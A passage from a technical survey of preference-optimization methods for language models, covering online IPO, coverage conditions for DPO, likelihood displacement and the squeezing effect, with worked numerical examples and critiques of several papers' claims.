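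In the region where the two were correlated, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both therefore varied by a factor of about 100, with KL about ten times as high as the penalty. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is correct for absolute changes (about 31 against 3) but not for proportional ones.

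The small-movement rule predicts the opposite gap for data from the reference policy, with the penalty about twice the KL divergence. One likely reason for the difference is that the summaries in the dataset came from various other models, so the policy may have changed more on its own outputs than on those summaries, which are used to compute the penalty. The upper part of the range is also too far from the reference for the rule to apply. A small absolute rise in the penalty accompanied a much larger rise in KL, which Tang and colleagues suggest could make training unstable.

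The other losses in the family gave similar curves, though the KL divergence fluctuated slightly more with the logistic loss. At small β, the median KL divergence during training was nearly the same for all of them, so the differences described earlier appeared only at large β.

### Online IPO

The sampling gap closes if the pairs come from the current policy throughout training. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this method online IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. At each step, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, and a separately trained preference model estimates the probability that raters would prefer the first. The algorithm averages the IPO loss over the two possible labels, weighted by their probabilities, and takes a gradient step, treating the responses as fixed.

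For IPO the gradient identity gives an exact result, because the squared loss has no higher-order terms:

(βρ − 1)² = 1 − 2βρ + β²ρ².

When the pairs come from the current policy, the last term contributes a multiple of the KL gradient, and the middle term contributes a multiple of the gradient of the policy's win rate. A step on the online IPO loss therefore has the same expected direction as a step that increases

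E_{y∼π, y'∼π̄}[p(y ≻ y')] − (β/2)·KL(π‖π_ref),

where π̄ is a frozen copy of the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues call the two gradients identical, which is true up to a positive constant.

Offline IPO favours responses with a high win rate against μ, whereas online IPO favours those with a high win rate against the policy itself, so their solutions differ. The stationary point of online IPO is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' preference, each subject to a KL penalty. At this equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing its strategy alone.

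Sampling from the current policy does not have the same effect on DPO, because the logistic loss has higher-order terms that the gradient identity doesn't cover. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if raters are evenly split. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution of the KL-regularized objective is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO.

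They also tested IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies. Their formula for its expected gradient omits a cross term. The formula is exact only without mixing, because ∇log π generally averages to zero only under π itself.

The experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model on news summarization, with PaLM 2 as the judge and three training runs per method. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO, 61% with the online normalized hinge and 79% with a reinforcement learning baseline that used a reward model. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD, which was within the noise. The best β was 2 for online IPO and 5 for online DPO, roughly consistent with the earlier conversion between the two losses, although the search covered only five widely spaced values.

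Online IPO also won 62% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG, which applies the KL penalty directly and has nearly the same expected gradient. Methods with the same expected gradient can still perform differently because tuning and the noise in each step also affect results. Calandriello and colleagues show that updating the probabilities of both responses in a pair, as IPO does, can reduce this noise under certain conditions.

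The online versions of IPO and DPO clearly outperformed the offline ones. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the setting strongly favoured online training, because the starting model already wrote good summaries. The online runs also learned from a preference model's probabilities instead of single human labels, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of computing the penalty on the current policy's samples.

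## Why the constraint holds only on the responses in the data

Sampling from the current policy matters because an offline loss depends on the policy only through the margins of the compared pairs. Each margin depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor changes neither the margins nor the loss. If that factor is below one, responses outside the data must gain the probability that the compared responses lose, since probabilities sum to one. The loss does not determine which responses gain it.

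### A case with one unseen response

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset compares only A with B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Trained policy | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| Log-ratio | −4.60 | −4.60 | 4.60 |

A and B have the same log-ratio, so the margin between them and the offline penalty are both zero. Every loss in the GPO family has the same value for the trained policy and the reference. If raters are evenly split between A and B, both policies are global minimizers of the DPO and IPO losses.

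The KL divergence from the reference is 0.01·(−4.60) + 0.99·4.60, or about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The largest possible value here is 4.61, for a policy that always answers C. An RLHF run would penalize this drift, because 99% of its samples would be C and each C would add a log-ratio of 4.60 to the penalty.

A clear preference between A and B also leaves the probability of C undetermined. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, the DPO loss at β = 1 is smallest when A is four times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.8s for A, 0.2s for B and 1 − s for C satisfy this for any s between 0 and 1. IPO or another value of β would change the ratio but leave s free.

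This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which guarantees only that the learned policy is optimal for some reward that fits the data. The trained policy in the table is optimal if C's reward exceeds A's and B's by 9.19β, and the data contain no comparison involving C to rule this out. A reward model trained on the same comparisons also extrapolates when it scores C, but developers can limit the range of its outputs. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the KL-regularized optimum gives C a probability of at most 0.07.

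### What a zero penalty means

A zero offline penalty implies less than the equality with the reference that Tang and colleagues infer from it. If the margin of a compared pair is zero, its two responses have the same log-ratio. So do any two responses that a chain of comparisons connects. Within each connected group, therefore,

π(y) = c·π_ref(y),

where the constant c can differ from group to group. A zero penalty means proportionality within groups, and equality only where c = 1.

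Two unconnected pairs can therefore have different constants even when together they include every possible response. If μ gives every response positive probability and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, all responses form one group. The group's total probability is 1 under both policies, so c must be 1.

A finite dataset is far from this case. If a prompt has N possible responses, N − 1 of their probabilities are free to vary, and a zero penalty on one labelled pair fixes only one of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already 2.5 billion possible two-token responses.

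### Minimizers of the DPO loss

When every pair has a single label, the set of minimizers includes policies that almost never give a preferred response. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that every global minimizer of the DPO loss then gives every pair an infinite margin, whatever the value of β.

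A corollary shows that, when the reference gives every response a positive probability, a policy is a global minimizer if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability. A softmax policy can only approach this, because its probabilities are never exactly zero. A global minimizer can give preferred responses arbitrarily small probabilities. If A beats B in the three-response example, always answering A minimizes the loss, but so does answering A once in a thousand times and C otherwise. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.7 nats from the reference, and the second has 4.6.

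Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions fairly realistic because most datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. However, giving each response its own parameters is not realistic, and doing so affects which minimizer training reaches.

The finite target margins of IPO and label smoothing keep B's probability above zero whenever A's is, but they constrain the probability of C, an unseen response, no more than DPO does.

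### How much coverage the guarantees need

The uniqueness theorem for IPO rules out this freedom by assumption. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimizer if μ, π_ref and the policy all have the same support. A language model gives every string a positive probability, so μ must do the same. Samples from another language model meet this condition only in the limit of infinite data.

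Better labels would not remove the requirement. Fisch and colleagues study a loss that uses the true reward instead of raters' choices:

E[(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β·m(y₁, y₂))²],

where m is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. They prove that its minimizer solves the KL-regularized objective if the data distribution gives positive probability to every pair of responses. They describe this result as a generalization of IPO, with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The losses do match, but the theorem needs one fixed reward per response, and a response can win one comparison and lose another.

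Full support says nothing about how rare a response may be. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure this with coverage, a concept from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. They assume that the data come from the reference policy and define two conditions:

- Global coverage requires π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C for every policy π and every response y. Because some policy always answers y, this means that π_ref(y) is at least 1/C for every response.
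- Partial coverage requires the same kind of bound, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most some value ε.

Global coverage is provably sufficient for DPO. It means that no policy can make a response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the data, the policy's value under the KL-regularized objective falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C·√ε. This guarantee is nearly useless for language models because C is so large. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a reference probability of e^(−200), and a policy could give that response a probability of 1, so C is at least e^200, or about 7 × 10^86.

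Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is necessary, by constructing a policy that fails without it. For example, a policy could give every covered response an implicit reward 0.1 lower than the optimal policy does. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the probabilities of those responses by e^(−1), so 63% of the probability moves to uncovered responses. The margins do not change, and the mean squared error of the implicit reward is only 0.01. If the reference gives the uncovered responses zero probability, as in the proof, the KL divergence is infinite. If it gives them e^(−200), the divergence is still over 100 nats. They state a similar result for IPO and conjecture that other offline losses fail in the same way.

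In their analysis, RLHF needs only partial coverage. If the learned reward lies between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, so coverage has to hold only for policies within that divergence. This bound can be loose (20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1), and the constant for partial coverage can also be very large.

The contrast between the methods also depends on RLHF's reward being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model could assign unlimited rewards to uncovered responses. They justify the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

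### Whether training reaches such policies

A bad minimizer matters only if training can reach it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute over this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They claim that every policy PPO can find from a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot find.

In one example, the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference label ranks the first response above the second. Probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimize the DPO loss. PPO cannot produce them because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at 0.

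The example depends on the reference policy assigning zero probability. If the reference is positive everywhere, the two sets of policies are the same by the equivalence theorem. For language models, the methods differ in which reward or policy training selects from the many that fit the data.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, reply that DPO training would never produce this policy either. They assume that each response has its own logit and that updating one logit barely affects the others. For one labelled pair at β = 1, their update formula changes the probability of an unseen response y by

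−γ·π(y)·σ(−ρ)·[π(y_w) − π(y_l)],

where γ > 0 depends on the learning rate. The change is proportional to π(y), so a response that starts at zero stays there. Both papers can be right, since Xu and colleagues describe minimizers of the loss and Ma and colleagues describe the path of gradient descent.

The formula is more informative about unseen responses with positive probability, whose probabilities do change. These rise while the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one and fall when it is less likely. Suppose one step raises the preferred response's logit by 0.5 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.5. If the preferred and rejected responses start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, an unseen response rises from 0.100 to 0.104. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3, it falls from 0.100 to 0.079.

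This conflicts with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), which states that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged. If each response has its own logit, the step leaves the uncovered response's logit unchanged but generally changes its probability because of normalization. Pan and colleagues' conclusion that datasets should include high-quality responses is sensible whether or not the theorem holds.

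Separate logits also prevent the worst outcomes. The probabilities of all unseen responses change by the same factor, so their ratios stay as they were in the reference. In the three-response example with evenly split raters, the average gradient at the reference is zero, so the policy never starts to move towards C. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, similarly question whether DPO would ever output the policy that Song and colleagues construct.

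Small experiments point in different directions:

- Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible responses each and few comparisons. DPO raised one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes, but PPO's KL penalty kept the affected responses unlikely.
- Ma and colleagues used 20 prompts and 20 responses and removed up to 40% of the prompt-response combinations from the data. They saw no clear problem with unseen responses and suspect that the earlier result came from an extreme setup. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing removed, 3.98 with 20% removed and 4.71 with 40% removed, which is too irregular to show an effect.
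- Song and colleagues treated 500 responses as independent and compared only the first 250 with each other. DPO raised the average probability of the rest.

The last result is surprising because, with one logit per response, gradient descent from a uniform policy can only lower the total probability of the unseen responses. Each update adds as much to one compared logit as it subtracts from another, and spreading logits apart around a fixed mean increases the sum of their exponentials. The paper's formula for the policy may explain the result, since it divides scores by their sum without exponentiating them. This may be a misprint, but under the formula as written, small gradient steps keep the sum of the squared scores constant, so the plain sum falls and unseen responses gain probability. The same loss on the same data can therefore raise or lower the total probability of unseen responses,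 depending on how the policy converts scores to probabilities.

### Shared parameters

For long texts, the total probability of unseen responses hardly matters, because it is close to one before training. If each response had its own logit, DPO would barely change what a language model writes. DPO's practical effects, good and bad, come from parameters that the compared responses share with all other responses.

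Sharing can make up for missing coverage. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose logits are w·φ(y) for a trainable vector w and fixed features φ of (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference policy is uniform, and the data compare only the first two responses. Let the true rewards be 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best and contradict its conclusion.)

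DPO learns from the comparisons that the second response is better than the first by 4.5. The only change in w that produces this gap also puts the third response 4.5 above the second. At β = 1, the policy gives the third response, which is the best but is not in the data, a probability of 0.99, and both compared responses become less likely. The ratio of the first two probabilities determines w, so they can no longer be scaled by a common factor while keeping that ratio, and the minimizer is unique.

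Here, the data must cover the space of features. In a larger test, Song and colleagues used 100 responses with 16 features each, and the data compared only 50 of them. DPO and an online method both made the best response more likely, although it was not in the data, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average.

When a policy's features track quality poorly, training moves probability to worse responses. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, which chooses each token independently of the others. In a simple example, the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "day", the reference policy is uniform, and the only preference pair ranks "good day" above "bad day". Training raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount, but doesn't change the logit of "day" because it appears in both responses.

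At first this helps, and the probability of "good day" rises from 0.11 to 0.16 by a margin of 2. At a margin of 8 it falls to 0.02, and the policy answers "good good" 96% of the time. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability shifts this way towards sequences that repeat whichever token most distinguishes the preferred response. A finite target margin does not necessarily prevent this shift, because IPO's target for this pair at β = 0.1 is 10, which is higher than 8. Transformers predict each token in context, so they need not behave like this, but the same mechanism may contribute to the drop in the probability of preferred responses that researchers have measured.

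### Full coverage with a restricted policy

Sharing parameters can cause failures even when the data cover every response. Gopalan and colleagues treat DPO as a problem in statistical estimation. They show that, with unlimited labels from Bradley-Terry raters, DPO chooses the policy that minimizes

Σ n(y, y')·KL(p(y, y')‖p_π(y, y')).

Here n is the number of times the data compare y with y', p is the raters' preference probability, and p_π is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. If some policy in the class matches p on every pair, the sum can reach zero, and the counts don't affect that solution. Otherwise the estimator is misspecified, meaning that the class doesn't contain the true answer, and DPO's solution is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

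Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform, which corresponds to θ = 0. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers the second's. The table gives the exact DPO solutions for β = 1.

| Comparisons in the data | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward |
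|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Almost only first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |

The raters have the same preferences in both datasets. When most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits the gap between those two, which in this policy class also lowers the probability of the best response. The resulting policy is worse than the reference on average. Exact maximization of the KL-regularized objective with the true reward could not produce a policy worse than the reference, even with the same single parameter, because staying at the reference incurs no KL penalty. The paper's proof uses a large-β approximation, but the effect also appears at β = 1.

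Song and colleagues' theorem that global coverage is sufficient for DPO still holds, because its bound grows with the error of the implicit reward. No value of θ makes that error small here, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Large language models have both weaknesses to some degree, since they can fit each labelled pair almost separately but cannot represent every possible policy. More varied comparisons reduce the number of policies that fit the data equally well, but they do not enable the model to represent the optimal policy.

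## Where probability goes during training

Many policies can minimize the same offline loss, so the one a model approaches depends on the updates made during training. On real models, these updates often lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The margin between preferred and rejected responses still grows because the log-probability of the rejected responses falls further.

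When training lowers the probability of the preferred responses, the probability of other responses must rise. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### How a step can lower the preferred response

Write g_w for the gradient of log π(y_w) with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l for the gradient of log π(y_l). A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. To first order, log π(y_w) changes by

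s·(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l),

and log π(y_l) changes by

−s·(‖g_l‖² − g_w·g_l),

where s > 0 combines the learning rate with the pair's weight. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same formulas for probabilities instead of log-probabilities. The margin changes by s·‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two responses depend on the parameters so similarly that pushing one down drags the other with it.

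If each response had its own logit, the bracket in the first formula would equal 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is positive, so the preferred response's probability would always rise. Displacement therefore comes from shared parameters.

A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a hidden vector. The logit of each next token is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Suppose all these vectors are single numbers, and the tokens' numbers are −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". Raters prefer "No" to "Never". Raising the hidden value by 1 raises the margin of "No" over "Never" by 1, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 2.

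| Increase in the hidden value | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598 over these rows while the model switches to the opposite answer. In real training the token vectors change too, which pushes "No" up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Jian and colleagues state as a corollary that the preferred response never loses more probability than the rejected one. This is correct for log-probabilities, but in this example "No" loses far more probability than "Never".

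Razin and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on real models. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred and dispreferred responses were each one token long. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
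|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because a capital letter or a leading space doesn't change the answer. In the other rows, some probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Limited model capacity and interference between training examples, the causes given in earlier explanations, are implausible here because the model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on one pair.

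### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an explanation based on the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers log π(y_l) reduces the logit of y_l and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's current probability, so the most likely response gains most. If y_l was already unlikely, lowering its probability frees little, and most of the gain comes from the remaining responses, which is called the squeezing effect.

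The table shows one step of size 1 for four responses with separate logits.

| | Most likely response | Preferred | Another response | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pushing the rejected response down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Pushing the rejected response down and the preferred one up | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

In the second row, the rejected response loses less than 0.01 in probability, but the most likely response gains 0.10. If the step had pushed down the response with probability 0.70 instead, the other three would all have gained.

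The third row shows the full DPO step, in which the preferred response's probability doubles. Razin and colleagues prove that this probability always rises in the linear model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, where the prompt's hidden vector stays fixed. The upward push on the preferred response outweighs the squeeze, so squeezing alone cannot cause displacement in that model. It may still contribute in a real network, because the upward and downward pushes act on different next-token distributions once two long responses diverge, and shared parameters can carry the squeeze from one response to the other.

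Squeezing also fits the timing of displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the same framework, describes how the preferred response's probability first rises, because training pushes it up directly, and later falls as the rejected response becomes very unlikely. Jian and colleagues also saw this probability rise slowly and then fall in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l changed from positive to negative. For models that also process images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces the effect to rejected responses that already have low probability under the model.

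Jian and colleagues state as a theorem that if a step lowers the probability of the preferred response, it also lowers that of the rejected one, and the probability goes mainly to y*, the most likely response. The first half follows from the formulas above. The second half needs more than the stated conditions, because the change in y* depends on its own gradient, which they don't restrict. For example, in another model with one hidden value, the most likely response could have a token value of −1.5 and a probability of 0.6, the preferred response −1 and 0.2, the rejected response −2 and 0.1, and an unrelated response 4 and 0.1. A step on the hidden value then lowers the probabilities of the first three, and only the unrelated response gains.

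Their experiment supports the milder claim that training can reinforce what the model already tended to produce, including its mistakes. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from the Qwen model and used the five most likely correct answers as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses. DPO raised the probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of y*, which was in neither group. This is not displacement, since the preferred answers became more likely.

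### Measurements on longer responses

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tracked the combined log probability of the preferred and rejected responses, log(π(y_w) + π(y_l)), while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback. It declined steadily under DPO. Both responses became less likely, and the rejected one declined faster. Cho and colleagues infer that probability moved to responses outside the data.

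The setup was extreme. The experiment ran once, making 100 passes over 1% of the dataset with a learning rate 50 to 100 times that of the main experiments. By the end, the model answered a simple equation by repeating one line over and over. The decline is also weak evidence about the total probability outside the data, which is close to one for long texts anyway. Cho and colleagues reasonably suggest that the probability of similar responses fell too, which would matter more.

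Their explanation for the fall is less convincing because it treats the network as adjusting probabilities, when it actually adjusts logits. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to π(y_l) contains the factor 1/π(y_l), which grows without limit as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, and they conclude that the rejected response comes to dominate training. However, the derivative of π(y_l) with respect to its own logit contains a factor of π(y_l), which cancels the 1/π(y_l).

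Responses drawn from the reference policy must become less likely on average whenever the policy differs from the reference, because their average log-ratio is E_{y∼π_ref}[log π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −KL(π_ref‖π), which is then negative. *MaPPO* (2025) reports that Rafailov and colleagues, in a paper after the one that introduced DPO, concluded from this that training must lower the probability of the preferred responses. That follows if the preferred responses are distributed like samples from the reference, as they roughly are when supervised fine-tuning has just fitted the model to them. Otherwise, the decline can come entirely from the rejected responses. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models with no fine-tuning stage, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause.

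In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured responses both inside and outside the training data. The table shows how log-probabilities changed after they trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of assistant dialogues.

| | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses | −11.90 | −0.95 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | −9.43 |
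| Unrelated responses | −27.55 | −7.82 |
| Margin | +14.45 | +8.48 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability (natural log) divides a probability by about 150,000. Under DPO, unrelated responses, which appeared in no comparison, fell even more than the rejected ones, while the model's most confident outputs gained 5.85. The fall in unrelated responses confirms that the downward push spreads far beyond the rejected ones. It isn't harmful in itself, because a good policy wouldn't produce unrelated responses.

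Displacement varied widely across models. On the same dataset, the preferred responses lost 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback LLaMA-7B's preferred responses gained 1.13. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone does not determine the effect. But LLaMA-7B may have changed less during training. On the first dataset, its rejected responses lost only 0.88, so its margin grew by less than 1, compared with 14 for Pythia. All the models used the same learning rate, and a longer run might have displaced LLaMA-7B's preferred responses too.

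### Similar pairs and lost refusals

Razin and colleagues developed a score to predict which pairs cause displacement. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes along the preferred response, and H_l the sum along the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The score has the same form as the displacement condition, g_w·g_l > ‖g_w‖², with hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly.

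They sorted UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of preferred responses fell more with higher-scoring subsets and rose with the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits between the two responses did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response that was longer than the preferred one. Almost all inner products between hidden vectors in these models are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

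The most serious consequences appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the refusals, which were preferred over compliant responses. After DPO training on these pairs, which should have increased refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell similarly on held-out prompts.

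For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" against "Never", in that pushing down one refusal made refusals in general less likely and compliance more likely. A reward model had chosen the winner in these pairs, but choosing it at random gave similar results, so the effect probably did not come from the reward model favouring the more compliant refusal. Training on only the pairs with two refusals, or only those with two compliant answers, also reduced refusals.

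Two changes to the data prevented the loss. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The other was to use human-labelled responses from a variety of models, which raised the preferred responses' probabilities. In the failed runs, the responses came from the model that training started from, so μ matched π_ref. Under the equivalence argument, this match is desirable, but here it produced pairs too similar to train on safely.

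### When displacement does harm

A preferred response is one of many acceptable texts, and supervised fine-tuning may have made its exact wording unusually likely. Its probability can fall while the policy's answers improve, as in the three-response example by Song and colleagues. Razin and colleagues note that DPO-trained models do well on general instruction following, and suggest that displacement is often benign in that setting. In Cho and colleagues' main experiments, which used ordinary settings, DPO raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 23.0 to 25.3.

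A mathematics problem has few correct solutions, so probability that leaves one will usually go to a wrong answer. Several groups have reported that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and Razin and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic displacement. A model can refuse a request in many ways, but training against one kind of refusal also made the others less likely, which caused the harm.

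It is less clear whether reducing displacement improves ordinary answers. Mouiche and Bahi's method weakens the downward push on rejected responses once they are unlikely. With two GPT models as judges, it won between 52% and 69% of comparisons with the corresponding unmodified losses. The evaluation used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 points.

### Logistic, squared and hinge losses

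At a given policy, the choice of loss barely affects the direction of displacement. The theorems of Razin and colleagues cover DPO, IPO and SLiC's comparison term together because, for a single pair, the loss affects the update only through its slope, which scales the whole update. With very small gradient steps on one pair, all three therefore follow the same path at different speeds. The plain and normalized hinges also follow this path, since subtracting a fixed reference margin doesn't change the gradient's direction.

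The losses differ in how far along the path they go, but a finite target margin prevents displacement only if displacement would start at a larger margin. In the "No" and "Never" example, a margin of 2 was enough to reverse the answer, while IPO's target at β = 0.1 is 10. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the single-token experiments with IPO.

With many pairs, the losses also weight them differently. At β = 0.1, DPO still gives a pair with a margin of 10 more than half its initial weight, while IPO and the normalized hinge give it none. The rejected responses in such pairs have often become unlikely, which is when squeezing is strongest. IPO should therefore cause less displacement in a long run, and Mouiche and Bahi's table is consistent with this. But IPO also reached a much smaller margin in that table, and the probability of preferred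 responses tends to rise before it falls, so a DPO run stopped at the same margin might have shown similar displacement.

Their gating method allows a better-matched comparison with IPO because one version reached the same margin, 8.48. With that version, preferred responses gained 1.17 and unrelated responses lost 1.42. With IPO, they lost 0.95 and 7.82 respectively. Training can therefore produce the same average margin but affect the rest of the distribution quite differently, depending on how hard it pushes down responses that are already unlikely.

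## Preference optimization as minimizing a divergence to the optimal policy

The KL-regularized objective defines the distribution that training should reach, the optimal policy π*, whereas a pairwise loss only constrains margins. Several methods therefore train the policy to match π*, and they differ in which divergence they minimize.

### The objective as a distance from π*

The derivation of π* showed that the objective divided by −β equals KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Multiplying by −β gives

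E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The constant β·log Z is the highest net value any policy can reach, and β·KL(π‖π*) is how far π falls short of it. In the earlier two-response example at β = 1, log Z is 0.916. The reference policy and the policy that always answers A each have a divergence of 0.223 from π*, so both have a net value of 0.693.

The identity holds for every policy. If a network cannot represent π*, then of the policies it can represent, the best under the RLHF objective is the one closest to π* in this divergence.

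Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used the identity to interpret RLHF as variational inference, in which the policy approximates the Bayesian posterior π*. Their proof sets β to 1 and absorbs other values of β into the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for general β and credits Korbak and colleagues and earlier work on control as inference.

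Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is needed even with a perfect reward, because it turns the problem into matching a target distribution. Choosing the target and approximating it are then separate decisions, and either can go wrong. The approximation can minimize a divergence other than KL(π‖π*), and they point to earlier fine-tuning methods that minimize KL(π*‖π).

### Forward and reverse KL

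The reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often gives responses that π* rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over responses from π*, so it is large when the policy rarely gives responses that π* often gives. Both are zero only when π equals π*, so the choice between them matters when the policy cannot represent π*.

The earlier one-parameter policy illustrates the difference. In that policy, raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. The three rewards are again 2, 3 and 1, and β is 1.

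| | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy π* | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 |
| Closest policy in reverse KL | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| Closest policy in forward KL | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2.28 |

Under the reverse KL, the policy can put too little probability on the first response in order to match the second, which is the best. The forward KL penalizes this more, so the policy spreads its probability more widely. The reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking, and the forward KL is called mean-seeking or mode-covering.

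### EXO and the K-response estimator

Computing the reverse KL directly requires the intractable constant Z. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, approximate it with a method called EXO, which compares two short lists of probabilities. For each prompt, EXO draws K responses y_1, …, y_K from the reference policy. It then computes a policy share and a reward share for each response:

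q_π(i) = exp(β_π·ℓ(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(β_π·ℓ(y_j)),

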